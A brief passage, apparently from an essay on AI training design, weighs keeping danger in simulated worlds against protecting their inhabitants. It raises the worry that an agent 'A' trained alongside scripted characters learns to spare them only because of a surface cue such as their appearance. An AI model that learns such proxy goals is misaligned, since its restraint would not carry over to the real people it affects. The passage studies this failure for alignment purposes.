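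To follow this advice, the designer has to leave the danger in the simulation, which conflicts with protecting everyone inside. The designer could reduce this conflict by using separate worlds, banning strikes wherever the inhabitants might have welfare and allowing them in training worlds where A's only companions are simple scripted characters. But A might then learn to spare the scripted characters for reasons that don't apply to anyone else, such as a penalty tied to their appearance.
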